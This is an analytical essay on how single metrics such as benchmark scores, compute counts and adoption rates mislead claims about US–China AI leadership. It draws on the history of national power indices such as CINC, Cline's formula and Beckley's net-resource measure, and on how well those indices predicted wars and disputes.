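# Why single metrics mislead judgments about who leads in AI

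## What does it mean to lead in AI?

Leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) is the standing of one country or company relative to others in building, supplying and using AI systems. Governments, investors and journalists often make these comparisons, usually between the United States and China or among a few large developers. They usually rely on a single number, such as a test score, a stock of chips, a count of researchers or a rate of adoption. Political scientists faced the same problem when they tried to reduce national power to a number, and much of what they learned applies to AI.

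Two figures from the spring of 2026 give different pictures of how far the United States leads China in AI. In April, the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI, 2026) put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". On May 1, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which evaluates AI models for the US government, reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. The Stanford figure comes from people voting between pairs of answers, and the CAISI figure comes from sets of test problems. Depending on which figure they saw, a reader would think the two countries were level or that the United States was most of a year ahead.

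### The questions inside "who leads"

People who ask who leads in AI often mean who has the best model that anyone can use today, but the answer depends on the task. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding on Arena, the voting platform behind the Stanford figure. A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI reported in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

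A government worried about what a rival could do next month cares more about the best model that exists than the best one released. Developers can use finished models in-house before releasing them, but CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models. If American developers held their models back for four months while Chinese developers released theirs at once, the American lead measured from public releases would be four months shorter than the real one. A change in release habits would change the measured lead even if nobody's ability changed. Outsiders rarely know how long these delays are.

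Leading in AI sometimes means having the most resources. American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, and Chinese firms control around ten percent, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article. But China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, according to Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026).

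Use is a separate measure of leadership, covering both how many of a country's people use AI and whose models people everywhere choose. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* points out that leadership in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself bring broad adoption at home. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Chan added that American companies earn far more money from the use of their models, so which country leads depends on whether one counts downloads or revenue.

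The rate of improvement also matters. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures in which the American lead in model performance falls from 15 percent early in 2026 to about 9 percent in May and about 3 percent by October. A follower that improves faster than the leader is still behind, but a forecaster will care more about the trend than the current order. Trends in different measures can also move in opposite directions. A month after the China Daily article, Wang wrote that the gap in compute between the two countries was still widening.

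Finally, people may mean the ability to get one's way, for example by setting the standards that others build on, denying a rival something it needs, or winning a contract or a war. Most of the political interest in AI leadership is in this ability, which is also the hardest kind of leadership to measure.

Several analysts have concluded that AI competition is not a single race. Chan said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* that the idea "flattens everything". The essay *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* lists five races between the United States and China, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations and to bring it into the economy. *The Myth of the AI Race* adds that an edge in one area does not automatically lead to an edge in another.

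The main disagreement is over that last claim. The Trump administration's 2025 action plan, "Winning the AI Race", rested on the view that whichever country dominates the technology will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. Political scientists call the ease of converting one kind of resource into another fungibility. If a country could convert one AI capability into all the others, only the race for that capability would matter, and a single metric might be enough. Chan agrees that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). But Chan also reports that Chinese policymakers mostly want cheap and efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in factories and machines. Those may be the wrong goals, but a metric built for the American goal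 is still a poor measure of China's progress toward them.

### Rank, gap and time lag

Two people who agree on what to measure can still describe the result differently. A rank is the order of the actors. A gap is the distance between them in the units of the metric. A time lag is how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now.

Ranks can hide large changes in the gap between competitors. Arena gives models Elo scores, and the difference between two scores gives the odds that one model beats the other. Fortune (2026), citing the Stanford data, reports that in May 2023 the top American model had more than 1,300 points and the top Chinese model fewer than 1,000. The gap was 5 points in February 2025 and 39 in March 2026. The United States ranked first and China second on all three dates, so a table of ranks would show no change. Ranks can also exaggerate small gaps.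 In March 2026 xAI ranked second among companies with 1,495 points and Google third with 1,494, which means that voters would split almost evenly between their models.

A follower's lag depends on both the gap in points and how fast the leader has been improving. If the leader has gained 10 points a month, a follower 60 points behind is where the leader was six months ago. If the leader has gained 20 points a month, the same gap is a lag of three months. The time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, or forward-looking lag, can't be calculated from the gap and lag alone because it depends on the follower's own pace. At 5 points a month, gaining 60 points takes a year.

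Which description of leadership matters depends on how advantage works in the case at hand. In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Nicholas Kitchen (2026) asks analysts to decide whether advantage depends on rank, the distance between the parties, or the distance from the leader before they choose a statistic. Rank matters a lot in a market where nearly everyone buys the best product, but little in translation or routine coding. According to *The Myth of the AI Race*, the difference between the best American and Chinese models in those tasks is already marginal, and a customer can reasonably choose by price.

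For dangerous capabilities, the lag between closed and open-weight models may be the most important measure. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), found that on tests of hacking skill, recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. This lag is roughly the time defenders have to fix their software before anyone can download the same ability, which they could not learn from a percentage difference in scores.

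### Metrics and what they stand for

A metric is a single measured quantity, and common AI metrics fall into four families. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90 percent. Compute metrics count chips or processing capacity. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, estimates that Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Talent metrics count researchers, their papers or their movements between countries. One example, from Chan's testimony, is the share of Chinese researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which reached as much as half in 2022. Deployment metrics measure how widely AI is used. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends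 and Insights* (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates first, with 70.1 percent of working-age people using AI, and the United States 21st, with 31.3 percent.

Each of these quantities is a proxy for leadership, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly. Kitchen's example is the Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps. Health has many dimensions and no natural unit, so the wearer tracks steps, which are easy to count. Kitchen warns that the wearer may then think only about steps and stop thinking about what it means to be healthy.

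Suppose the wristband's maker adds a sleep reading and combines it with the step reading into one "health score". That score is a composite index, a single number made by combining several metrics according to a rule. Each metric's weight is its share of influence on the score. Anna scores 90 for steps and 40 for sleep, while Ben scores 50 for steps and 85 for sleep. If steps carry 70 percent of the weight and sleep 30 percent, Anna gets 75 and Ben 60.5. If the maker swaps the weights, Anna gets 55 and Ben 74.5, so Ben now ranks higher even though neither of them has changed their habits.

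Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its maker says it measures. A step count has little validity as a measure of health for a swimmer, or for somebody who walks all day with an undiagnosed heart condition. Counting steps more precisely would not help, because the number of steps these people take is a poor indicator of their health.

AI rankings involve the same choices. CAISI's eight-month figure rests on a composite that weights five domains equally: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. This rule is defensible, but a bank or a hospital would have little reason to adopt it. On validity, Stanford HAI itself relays a warning that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the platform rather than general capability.

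### Power as a capacity

A government that wants to lead in AI generally wants the power it expects leadership to bring. Political scientists have had a good deal of trouble defining power. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl observed that people are tempted to suppose the word refers to some definite thing because so many people in so many periods have felt the need for it. The same temptation exists with "lead," which may not refer to one definite thing.

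In Dahl's definition, one party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do. Saying that a country "has power" is therefore incomplete without saying over whom and in what matter. Kitchen also draws on the philosopher Peter Morriss to distinguish power, which is a capacity, from influence, which usually refers to the successful use of that capacity.

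Treating power as a capacity exposes two mistakes. Kitchen calls the first the exercise fallacy, which is confusing power with its successful exercise. The United States failed to get what it wanted in Vietnam, yet few people would say it was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s. Power raises the chance of prevailing but does not guarantee it, so a single defeat or victory is weak evidence about who had more of it. In AI, the same error is inferring ability directly from a public success. A company that holds back its best model still has all its capacity. Topping a leaderboard one week is a single success under one set of rules. The claim that K3 had erased America's lead relied heavily on a success of this kind.

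The vehicle fallacy is the mistake of confusing power with the resources that produce it. Kitchen compares resources to a bottle of whiskey on a shelf, which can make someone drunk only if they drink it, and how drunk they get depends on the drinker and the setting. Soldiers, money and chips work the same way. American control over advanced chips is one of the largest resource advantages in AI, and Washington has used it to restrict exports to China, in October 2022 and again in 2023. Chan finds the results mixed. The controls slowed Chinese developers in the near term by making large-scale compute harder to get, but those developers stayed close behind, probably through more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing centres abroad and training on the outputs of American models. The controls also pushed Beijing into a national effort to make its own chips.

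Kitchen warns against treating either successes or resources as good evidence of power. Together, the warnings seem to leave an analyst with nothing to examine, and Kitchen concedes the difficulty, since the only way to verify a capacity is to see it produce effects. An analyst can address this by spelling out a causal theory before collecting data. The theory has to explain how well the metric captures the resource, which effects the resource could produce and how likely they are, under what conditions and at what cost. For a count of chips, the analyst would have to say who can use them, how much capability a developer gets out of each one, and what the owner hopes to achieve with that capability. This work is slow and seldom produces a ranking. Most scholars of international relations who wanted to compare states counted resources instead, because it was quicker.

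## How have scholars measured national power?

The most obvious resource to count is the size of a country's economy. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services a country produces for final use in a year. Some early researchers on war measured power by GDP because a bigger economy can pay for bigger forces, according to the textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War*. Economists had developed GDP to track slumps and plan production in the 1930s and 1940s. It appealed to scholars of power because it shows the size of the gaps between countries as well as their ranking. Without quantitative data, it is hard to determine how far one state's power exceeds another's, according to *Multi and Double Variable Evaluations for Measuring State Capability* (2024).

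To compare countries' GDPs, analysts convert them into one currency in one of two ways. Suppose a country produces 1,000 billion crowns' worth of goods. If banks sell a dollar for 10 crowns, its GDP at market exchange rates is $100 billion. But if 5 crowns buy at home what a dollar buys in the United States, its GDP at purchasing power parity is $200 billion. The better conversion depends on what the government wants to buy, because it pays for imported fighter jets at the market exchange rate but pays conscripts and buys local cement at domestic prices.

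Measured GDP can also change when the economy has not. In 2014 Nigeria's statisticians revised the baseline for their estimates, which raised the country's GDP by 89 percent overnight. Kitchen remarks that no serious scholar would think Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful, although many power formulas would imply it.

### Six shares and an average

J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) in a 1972 chapter, "Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820-1965", which studied how the distribution of capabilities among the major powers related to war. CINC gives researchers a measure closer to military strength than GDP for comparing states over two centuries, and it has become the most widely used measure of power in research on conflict. The first data set covered only major powers, but the current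 edition, the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers all states from 1816 to 2022.

The codebook for an earlier edition, the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), defines power as a nation's ability to exercise and resist influence, and treats material capabilities as one of several sources of that ability. The project chose only indicators that meant roughly the same thing in every country and every decade, which ruled out most modern technology. It left out geography because the value of a location depends on which two states are compared. It also left out the quality of institutions and leaders, reasoning that they affect how efficiently a state uses its capabilities but are not capabilities themselves.

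Two components remained for each of three dimensions, military, industrial and demographic.

| Component | What the project counts |
|---|---|
| Military personnel | Troops under national command and ready for combat on January 1, without reserves |
| Military expenditure | Spending in the year, in current pounds to 1913 and current dollars from 1914 |
| Iron and steel production | Tons of output |
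| Primary energy consumption | All energy sources, in the equivalent tons of coal |
| Total population | Everyone in the country |
| Urban population | Residents of cities above 100,000 people to 2001, and above 300,000 from 2002 |

For each year, the project divides a state's amount of each component by the total for all states, so a state with 300,000 soldiers in a world of 20 million has a share of 0.015. It then averages the state's six shares to get its CINC score. The codebook's example is a state with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076, which add up to 0.186 and give a score of 0.031. A state with a score of 1 would have all the world's soldiers, steel and people. The United States in 1945 has the highest score on record, according to the *cow_nmc* documentation page for peacesciencer, a software package that conflict researchers use.

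Averaging the shares gives every component the same weight, so one percent of the world's soldiers counts as much as one percent of its steel. This favours populous states, because half of the components are headcounts. A state with 20 percent of the world's people, city dwellers and soldiers, and 6 percent of its steel, energy use and military spending, would score 0.13. A state with 6 percent of the headcounts and 18 percent of everything else would score 0.12, although it makes three times as much steel and spends three times as much on its forces. Kitchen objects that all such indices lack a common standard for weighing one kind of resource against another, so whoever builds one has to choose the weights more or less arbitrarily. The Global Power Index, a later measure from the Relative National Power project, also uses shares of world totals, but its weights change from period to period,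 so its makers have to defend more choices.

Within a component, every unit counts the same whichever state owns it. The codebook calls this assumption "sometimes questionable" and adds that the project was not ready to weight nations differently. Kitchen points out, for example, that cost overruns, rising veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement raise military spending without adding capability, while current-year spending leaves out the ships and tanks that a state bought a decade ago.

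The data also have gaps. When a component is missing, the project averages the shares it has. Suppose a state's share is 0.02 on five components and 0.08 on military spending. Its score should be 0.03, but if its government keeps the spending secret, as governments often have reason to do, the project will record 0.02. Military spending is missing for about 14 percent of all entries between 1816 and 2001, far more than any other component, according to the appendix *Lack of change in CINC scores across time*. An error in a single component can also change the total substantially. One edition listed Russia with 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about 1 million. When the project corrected the typing error, Russia's CINC score for that year fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

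CINC was meant to capture what scholars agreed were the main components of capability. Its codebook says the aim was not to build the best predictor of success in diplomacy, crisis or war. Kitchen thinks that policy analysts have since misread such indices as forecasts of a state's ability to impose its will. An index that helps a historian describe how capabilities were distributed in 1870 may not help a minister decide whether to confront a particular rival.

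### How a newcomer can reverse the order

Because CINC consists of shares, a state's score depends on which other states are in the comparison. If a new state enters, the other states' shares fall, usually by different proportions, so their scores also change relative to one another.

An index of national power might average each state's share of the world's steel production and soldiers. If State A makes 60 of the world's 100 units of steel and has 35 of its 100 units of soldiers, and State B has the rest, B leads by 0.525 to 0.475. If a third state then joins the comparison with 100 units of soldiers and no steel, A leads B by 0.3875 to 0.3625, even though neither state's steel production or number of soldiers has changed.

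| | Steel | Soldiers | Average of shares | Geometric mean of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: A | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.475 | 0.458 |
| Before: B | 40 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 0.525 | 0.510 |
| After: A | 60 of 100 | 35 of 200 | 0.3875 | 0.324 |
| After: B | 40 of 100 | 65 of 200 | 0.3625 | 0.361 |
| After: newcomer | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 0.25 | 0 |

On the average of shares, A now leads B by 0.3875 to 0.3625, though neither has gained or lost any soldiers. The newcomer made soldiers count for less relative to steel. Before it arrived, a unit of either added 0.005 to a state's score. Now a unit of steel still adds 0.005, but a unit of soldiers adds only 0.0025, so B's 30 extra units of soldiers no longer outweigh A's 20 extra units of steel.

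Kadera and Sorokin (2004), in *Measuring national power*, proved that changes in the comparison group create errors in CINC, and then looked for these errors among the major powers. They found that the index showed overtakings that had not happened, hid some that had, and shifted the timing of others. This matters most for power transition theory, which holds that war is likelier when a rising state catches up with the dominant one. A researcher testing that theory on CINC scores could be matching wars to overtakings that never happened, and Kadera and Sorokin did find spurious links between transitions and conflict.

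Kadera and Sorokin's remedy is the Geometric Indicator of National Capabilities (GINC), which keeps the shares but replaces the ordinary average with a geometric mean. For two components, this is the square root of the product of the two shares, and for six it is the sixth root of the product of all six. In the example, B leads A by a ratio of about 1.11 to 1 both before and after the newcomer arrives. Doubling the world total of soldiers halves both states' shares of soldiers, so both scores fall by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. Kadera and Sorokin recommend GINC for comparing pairs of states, especially when the membership of the group changes often.

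The fault does more damage when the newcomers are large. Most were tiny, but China was a major exception, with a score of 0.174 when the project began counting it in 1860. According to the appendix on CINC scores, existing members lost an average of 0.005 that year, and no later arrival moved the average by more than 0.001. But the 1860 average includes dozens of small states whose scores could not fall much. The two states that entered that year accounted for about a fifth of the world total, so a great power with a score of 0.25 would typically have lost around 0.05, ten times the average. The problem is minor for a study of all states over two centuries but may matter for a study of a few great powers.

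The geometric mean also has a weakness, because a zero in any component makes the whole score zero. In the last row of the table, the newcomer has half the world's soldiers but scores zero. In the CINC data, iron and steel production is zero in more than half of all entries. An analyst could replace each zero with a small number, but the score would then depend heavily on the number chosen. If one of six components is zero, changing its replacement from 0.0001 to 0.000001 cuts the state's score by more than half.

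### Strategy and will

CINC leaves out how well a state uses what it has. Ray Cline, a former senior official of the Central Intelligence Agency, put it in. Cline's *World Power Assessment* (1975) was a guide for American policymakers in the Cold War, and its formula for perceived power is

P = (C + E + M) × (S + W).

In Cline's formula, C is "critical mass" (population and territory), E is economic capability (national income, energy, minerals, industry, food and trade), and M is military capability, both nuclear and conventional. Cline gave each state points for these three and added them up. S is strategic purpose and W is the will to pursue the strategy. The analyst judges both, on a scale where a combined value of 1 is normal.

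Because the material score is multiplied by the analyst's ratings of strategy and will (S + W), those ratings strongly affect the result. Suppose a large state has 400 material points but, in the analyst's view, a muddled strategy and a weary public, for a combined S + W of 0.7. It scores 280, while a smaller state with 300 points and a combined rating of 1.2 scores 360. If a more optimistic analyst rates the large state's strategy and will at 0.95, it scores 380 and takes the lead. The material data can't settle which analyst is right, and Cline's method left that to the assessor's judgment.

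Cline's formula does address a real problem. RAND, an American research organisation, raised a related concern in a study of intelligence assessments, warning that visible military indicators give an incomplete and perhaps misleading picture of a country's true power. It proposed a framework to help intelligence agencies judge the capabilities of countries that might come to rival the United States. Cline goes further by putting a number on will, rather than only calling for better information about it. Kitchen notes that the makers of aggregate indices tend to check them with a "smell test", asking whether the ranking looks right. Cline's formula is especially open to this, because an analyst who dislikes the ranking can adjust S and W until it looks better, and the result then mostly reflects what the analyst already believed.

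### Gross and net resources

GDP, CINC and the material half of Cline's formula all measure gross resources, the total a state has. But a state has to use much of that total to produce its output, feed its population and police its territory. Only the remainder, its net resources, is available for competing with other states. Gross measures therefore overstate the power of large, poor countries. A country with a billion farmers, for example, may produce an enormous harvest but need nearly all of it to feed them.

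Michael Beckley's "The Power of Nations" (*International Security*, 2018) proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per person to better compare great powers, above all the United States and China. GDP represents a country's size, and GDP per person represents its efficiency, because Beckley reasoned that poor countries lose a larger share of their output to costs. A state with an output of 10 and a population of 10 has an output per person of 1, so it scores 10 × 1 = 10. A state with an output of 8 and a population of 2 has an output per person of 4, so it scores 8 × 4 = 32. The more populous state leads on GDP alone but has less than a third of the other's score on Beckley's measure.

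This measure is appealing because it needs only two numbers, which are available for many countries over long periods. But it doesn't subtract costs from output, and the margins it gives are hard to interpret. The smaller state in the example produces only 8 units, so its net resources cannot exceed 8. For its true advantage to be 3.2 to one, the populous state would have to keep no more than 2.5 of its 10 units after costs. That may be realistic for a nineteenth-century agrarian empire, but it is a strong assumption about every populous country. The formula also equals GDP squared divided by population, which has the slightly odd consequence that an extra person raises a country's score only if that person produces more than half the average output.

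Anders, Fariss and Markowitz's *Bread Before Guns or Butter* (2020) took the more literal route. Their measure, surplus domestic product (SDP), is GDP minus the cost of keeping the population alive at a bare minimum:

SDP = GDP − (subsistence cost per person × population).

A surplus measure of national power separates the income a state could spend on arms from the income its people need to survive. Suppose one state has 10 people and an income of 10 units, while another has 2 people and an income of 8. If subsistence takes 0.5 units a person, the populous state has a surplus of 10 − 5 = 5 units and the smaller one has 8 − 1 = 7, so the smaller state leads. If subsistence takes only 0.1 units a person, the populous state leads by 9 to 7.8. The order changes at 0.25, so the researcher's choice of subsistence level can decide which state leads.

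Subtracting subsistence matters most when comparing past economies or poor countries. When average income is 20 times subsistence, the subtraction removes only 5 percent of GDP, so SDP and GDP are nearly equal. SDP also leaves out the cost of policing the population, which Beckley's argument includes. For most of the period historians of war study, GDP is itself an estimate. In the peacesciencer package, for example, the file *R/add_sdp_gdp.R* replaces the 2020 figures with the researchers' own revised simulations.

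### Measures of fighting power

All of these measures concern what a state could in principle devote to a contest. Mark Souva's material military power, which covers 1865 to 2019, is narrower. It gives a yearly figure for each country's military strength, combining the quantity of its military resources with the technological quality of its weapons. The inclusion of quality is the main difference from CINC, which counts 100,000 soldiers the same whether they have rifles or tanks. But the measure is of little use for judging a long war, in which a state with a small army and a large industry can build a new army, as the United States did after 1940.

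Every index so far gives each country its own number, and conflict researchers combine two of these numbers to compare a pair of countries. They usually use the capability ratio, which is A's CINC score divided by the sum of A's and B's. If A has 0.12 and B has 0.04, the ratio is 0.75. Nobody has checked the ratio against actual contests, so 0.75 doesn't mean A has a 75 percent chance of winning. The ratio would also be 0.75 for two tiny states with scores of 0.003 and 0.001, and it would be the same whether A's advantage lay in steel or in farmers.

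In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) set out to replace the capability ratio with a real probability. Their Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score estimates how a military dispute between two given states would end. It uses the same components as CINC, but the record of past disputes determines how much each one counts. Kenkel and Carroll list the steps in *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power*. They first filled the gaps in the data by multiple imputation, which means making several complete copies of the data set with different plausible values in the empty cells. They then trained a combination of several machine learning models (an ensemble) to predict who had won each dispute from the two states' components. Finally, they used the ensemble to produce estimates for other pairs of states. They report that the score predicts how disputes end far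 better than the capability ratio does.

This method removes the arbitrary weights. The models can also pick up combinations that an average cannot represent, such as a large population helping only a state that has the industry to arm it. DOE scores fit Dahl's view of power as a relation better than the other measures do, because each score belongs to a pair of states rather than to one country. However, the scores may not produce a consistent ranking of countries, since the method does not guarantee that if A would probably beat B and B would probably beat C, then A would probably beat C.

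The models behind the score can be trained only on disputes that took place, but states that expect to lose badly often give way before a dispute begins. The estimate for two distant countries that have never had a dispute with each other is extrapolated from countries that have. The score also covers only military disputes, so predicting who would prevail in a trade negotiation would require training on records of trade negotiations.

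*The Balance of Power and War* compares many measures of national power and finds that they all correlate strongly, so replacing one with another seldom changes a study's results much. This is more useful to someone studying 200 countries than to someone asking which of two countries leads, because most of the correlation comes from the enormous gap between large and small states, on which every sensible measure agrees. The two invented states with outputs of 10 and 8 would rank next to each other near the top of any list that extended to Luxembourg and Nauru. GDP and Beckley's measure could correlate almost perfectly across that whole list and still disagree about which of the two comes first.

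## Did indices of national power predict who prevailed?

When two measures disagree about which of two countries is stronger, scholars can check which country won. Michael Beckley's "The Power of Nations" (2018) did this, comparing gross measures such as GDP and CINC with GDP multiplied by GDP per person, a proxy for net resources. The net measure predicted winners better, but the size of its advantage is hard to interpret because the record contains few wars and omits conflicts that one side was too weak to start.

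### Two centuries of wars

Beckley studied long rivalries in which one great power had more gross resources and the other had more net resources, because only those cases can show which measure better predicts the winner. In the nineteenth century China's economy was larger than Britain's, but Britain won both Opium Wars. China also had a larger economy than Japan when Japan defeated it in 1895 and occupied Manchuria in 1931. Russia had far more people and soldiers than Germany, yet it collapsed in 1917 while most of the German army was fighting France and Britain. In all these rivalries, and in the Cold War, the side with more net resources prevailed.

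The results depend partly on the end date chosen for each rivalry. Japan failed to subdue China in eight years of full-scale war after 1937, and in 1945 it lost all the territory it had taken. Germany and Russia fought again from 1941, and Germany lost even though, by the usual estimates, it had the higher product of GDP and GDP per person. That defeat isn't a clean test of the measure, because Germany was also fighting Britain and the United States by the time it lost. Russia's defeat in 1917 isn't a clean test either, because Germany was fighting other powers then too.

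In *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a debate about the 2018 book in which Beckley extended his argument, Joshua Shifrinson doubts that a state's costs limit its power as much as Beckley supposes. Germany and the Soviet Union both became great powers while often suppressing the welfare of their own people. A government willing to let its citizens go without can free up resources that a formula based on average income counts as already spent.

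Beckley also counted how often the side with the higher score won in bilateral wars and military disputes between 1816 and 2010. The net measure identified the winner 8 to 10 percentage points more often than the gross measures in wars, and 6 points more often in disputes.

These percentages rest on few wars. The Correlates of War Project lists fewer than a hundred wars between states since 1816, and many had more than two participants, so 8 to 10 points amounts to fewer than ten wars. Only the wars on which two measures disagree can show which is better. Suppose a test covers 60 wars, GDP and the net measure favour different sides in 15 of them, and the side with more net resources won 10 of those 15. The net measure is then correct for five more wars than GDP, an advantage of roughly 8 points, but tossing a coin for each of the 15 would pick at least 10 winners about 15 percent of the time.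 The result for disputes is probably firmer, because there have been far more disputes than wars, but a dispute can be as minor as a threat or a show of force.

In the remaining test, Beckley reran about two dozen published studies that included a measure of power. In most of them, substituting the net measure made the statistical model fit the data more closely. This is useful evidence that the net measure contains information the others lack. It is weaker evidence about who wins, since researchers often include power in studies of other questions, such as whether two states fight at all.

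Henderson and Bayer (2018), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, compared wealth, democracy and military capabilities as predictors of victory in wars between states. Each of the three raised the chance of victory in their statistical models, and states with greater military capabilities were more likely to win whether or not they were wealthier or more democratic. An analyst who replaced a count of military strength with a measure of economic efficiency, such as wealth per person, would therefore lose information that helps predict the winner.

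### The Soviet Union

The older indices did worst at predicting the outcome of the Cold War. Cline's 1977 index rated the Soviet Union about twice as powerful as the United States, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The analyst's ratings of strategy and will alone can produce a gap that large.

CINC contains no such judgments, but it also ranked the Soviet Union ahead of the United States in the 1970s and for most of the 1980s. The Soviet Union had more people and more soldiers, and from the early 1970s it produced more steel. By then these quantities had become poor proxies for military strength. Mauro Gilli, another of the roundtable's reviewers, quotes the chief of the Soviet General Staff conceding in 1983 that "numbers of troops and weapons mean little". The general thought that modern military power depended on computers, which American children played with before starting school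 and which some offices of the Soviet defence ministry did not have. CINC leaves out most modern technology, so it could not reflect this difference.

Ranking the United States and the Soviet Union by GDP would have given the right order throughout. The case therefore counts against CINC and Cline's formula, but it gives Beckley's measure no advantage over plain GDP except in the size of the American lead. Estimates of that lead vary widely. Shifrinson reads Beckley's data as giving the United States nearly nine times the Soviet Union's net resources. Layne writes that Soviet GDP never exceeded 40 percent of America's. Beckley's own reply in the roundtable puts Soviet GDP at roughly 60 percent of the American level and income per person at 50 percent. Multiplying those figures gives the Soviet Union 0.3 of the American score, an American lead of about 3.3 to one. With Layne's 40 percent,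 and treating the two populations as equal, the score is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the lead is more than six to one. Because Beckley's formula multiplies GDP by GDP per person, it magnifies any error in estimating GDP, and estimates of the Soviet economy were always uncertain. Gilli recalls that Paul Samuelson, a Nobel laureate in economics, was still praising the Soviet command economy in a 1989 textbook edition.

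Shifrinson's main objection is that the Soviet Union competed with the United States for more than forty years, when a lead of nine to one should have made the contest short and one-sided. Most scholars, including Beckley, say the period had two superpowers. Shifrinson concludes that there must be some threshold of resources above which a state can mount a serious challenge, whatever its costs, and that Beckley never says where it lies.

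Beckley answered that a challenger need not match the leader but must be "in the same ballpark", as the Soviet Union was. It spent more on defence than the United States, matched American technology in many military fields, and had an army that might have overrun central Europe. These reasons are sensible, but defence spending and army size are gross measures, which Beckley's method was supposed to improve on. Gross resources may better predict whether a state can sustain a contest, while net resources may better predict how it ends.

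How accurate CINC looks also depends on when it is tested. In 1975, North Vietnamese troops took Saigon and the Soviet Union produced more steel than the United States, so an analyst checking CINC against recent events would have found little wrong with it.

### Learning the weights from past disputes

Carroll and Kenkel tested how well the capability ratio, which compares two states' CINC scores, predicts the outcomes of military disputes, and found it "barely better than random guessing". Their own score, DOE, was an order of magnitude better, although they built it from the same underlying data.

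This finding doesn't necessarily contradict Beckley's, that the stronger side usually wins, because the two tests measure different things. Beckley counted how often the favoured side won. DOE gives three probabilities for each pair of states, one for each side winning and one for a stalemate, and most military disputes end in stalemate.

A measure of national power can identify the winner in most disputes that have one and still barely improve forecasts of how disputes end. Suppose that of 100 disputes, 80 end in stalemate, the stronger side wins 14 and the weaker side wins 6. The stronger side won 70 percent of the 20 disputes with a winner. A forecaster who knows these overall rates but not which side is stronger would give a probability of 80 percent to a stalemate and 10 percent to a win by each side. Knowing which side is stronger changes the last two figures to 14 and 6 percent. Statisticians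 often grade such forecasts by log loss, a penalty that grows as the forecaster gives a lower probability to what actually happens. Here, knowing the stronger side cuts the average penalty from 0.639 to 0.623, a reduction of less than 3 percent.

The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about DOE, since ten times a tiny improvement on guessing may still leave most of the uncertainty in place. But DOE does show that CINC's six components held much more information about disputes than their simple average captured, so much of CINC's weakness came from the rule for combining them.

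Changing the measure can also change a study's conclusion. Carroll and Kenkel replaced the capability ratio with DOE in a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues of how the balance of power and the division of benefits between two states affect the chance of conflict. Contrary to the original result, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state with fewer benefits held most of the power. They then made the same replacement in 18 other studies of pairs of states. The models usually fit better, both on the data used to estimate them and on held-out data. Testing on held-out data is a stricter check than the one Beckley applied to published studies.

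Beckley objects that a score trained on outcomes cannot be used to explain them. A historian who says that A beat B because A had the higher DOE score is saying only that A resembled states that had beaten states resembling B. This may be a good forecast, but it gives no reason why A won. Testing the score on new disputes would show that the models were not simply fitted to the disputes they were trained on, but it still would not explain why A won. This is an old problem in the study of power. Guzzini (2009) points out in *On the measure of power and the power of measure* that it is circular to define power as control over outcomes and then use power to explain outcomes.

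The objection is right about studies of who wins, but it is much weaker elsewhere. To find out whether democracies fight each other less often, a researcher has to hold the balance of military strength constant, and a good forecast of who would win is close to what they need for that. A minister deciding whether to confront a neighbour may also care more about the forecast than the explanation, though the explanation matters more when the minister asks what to buy to improve the odds.

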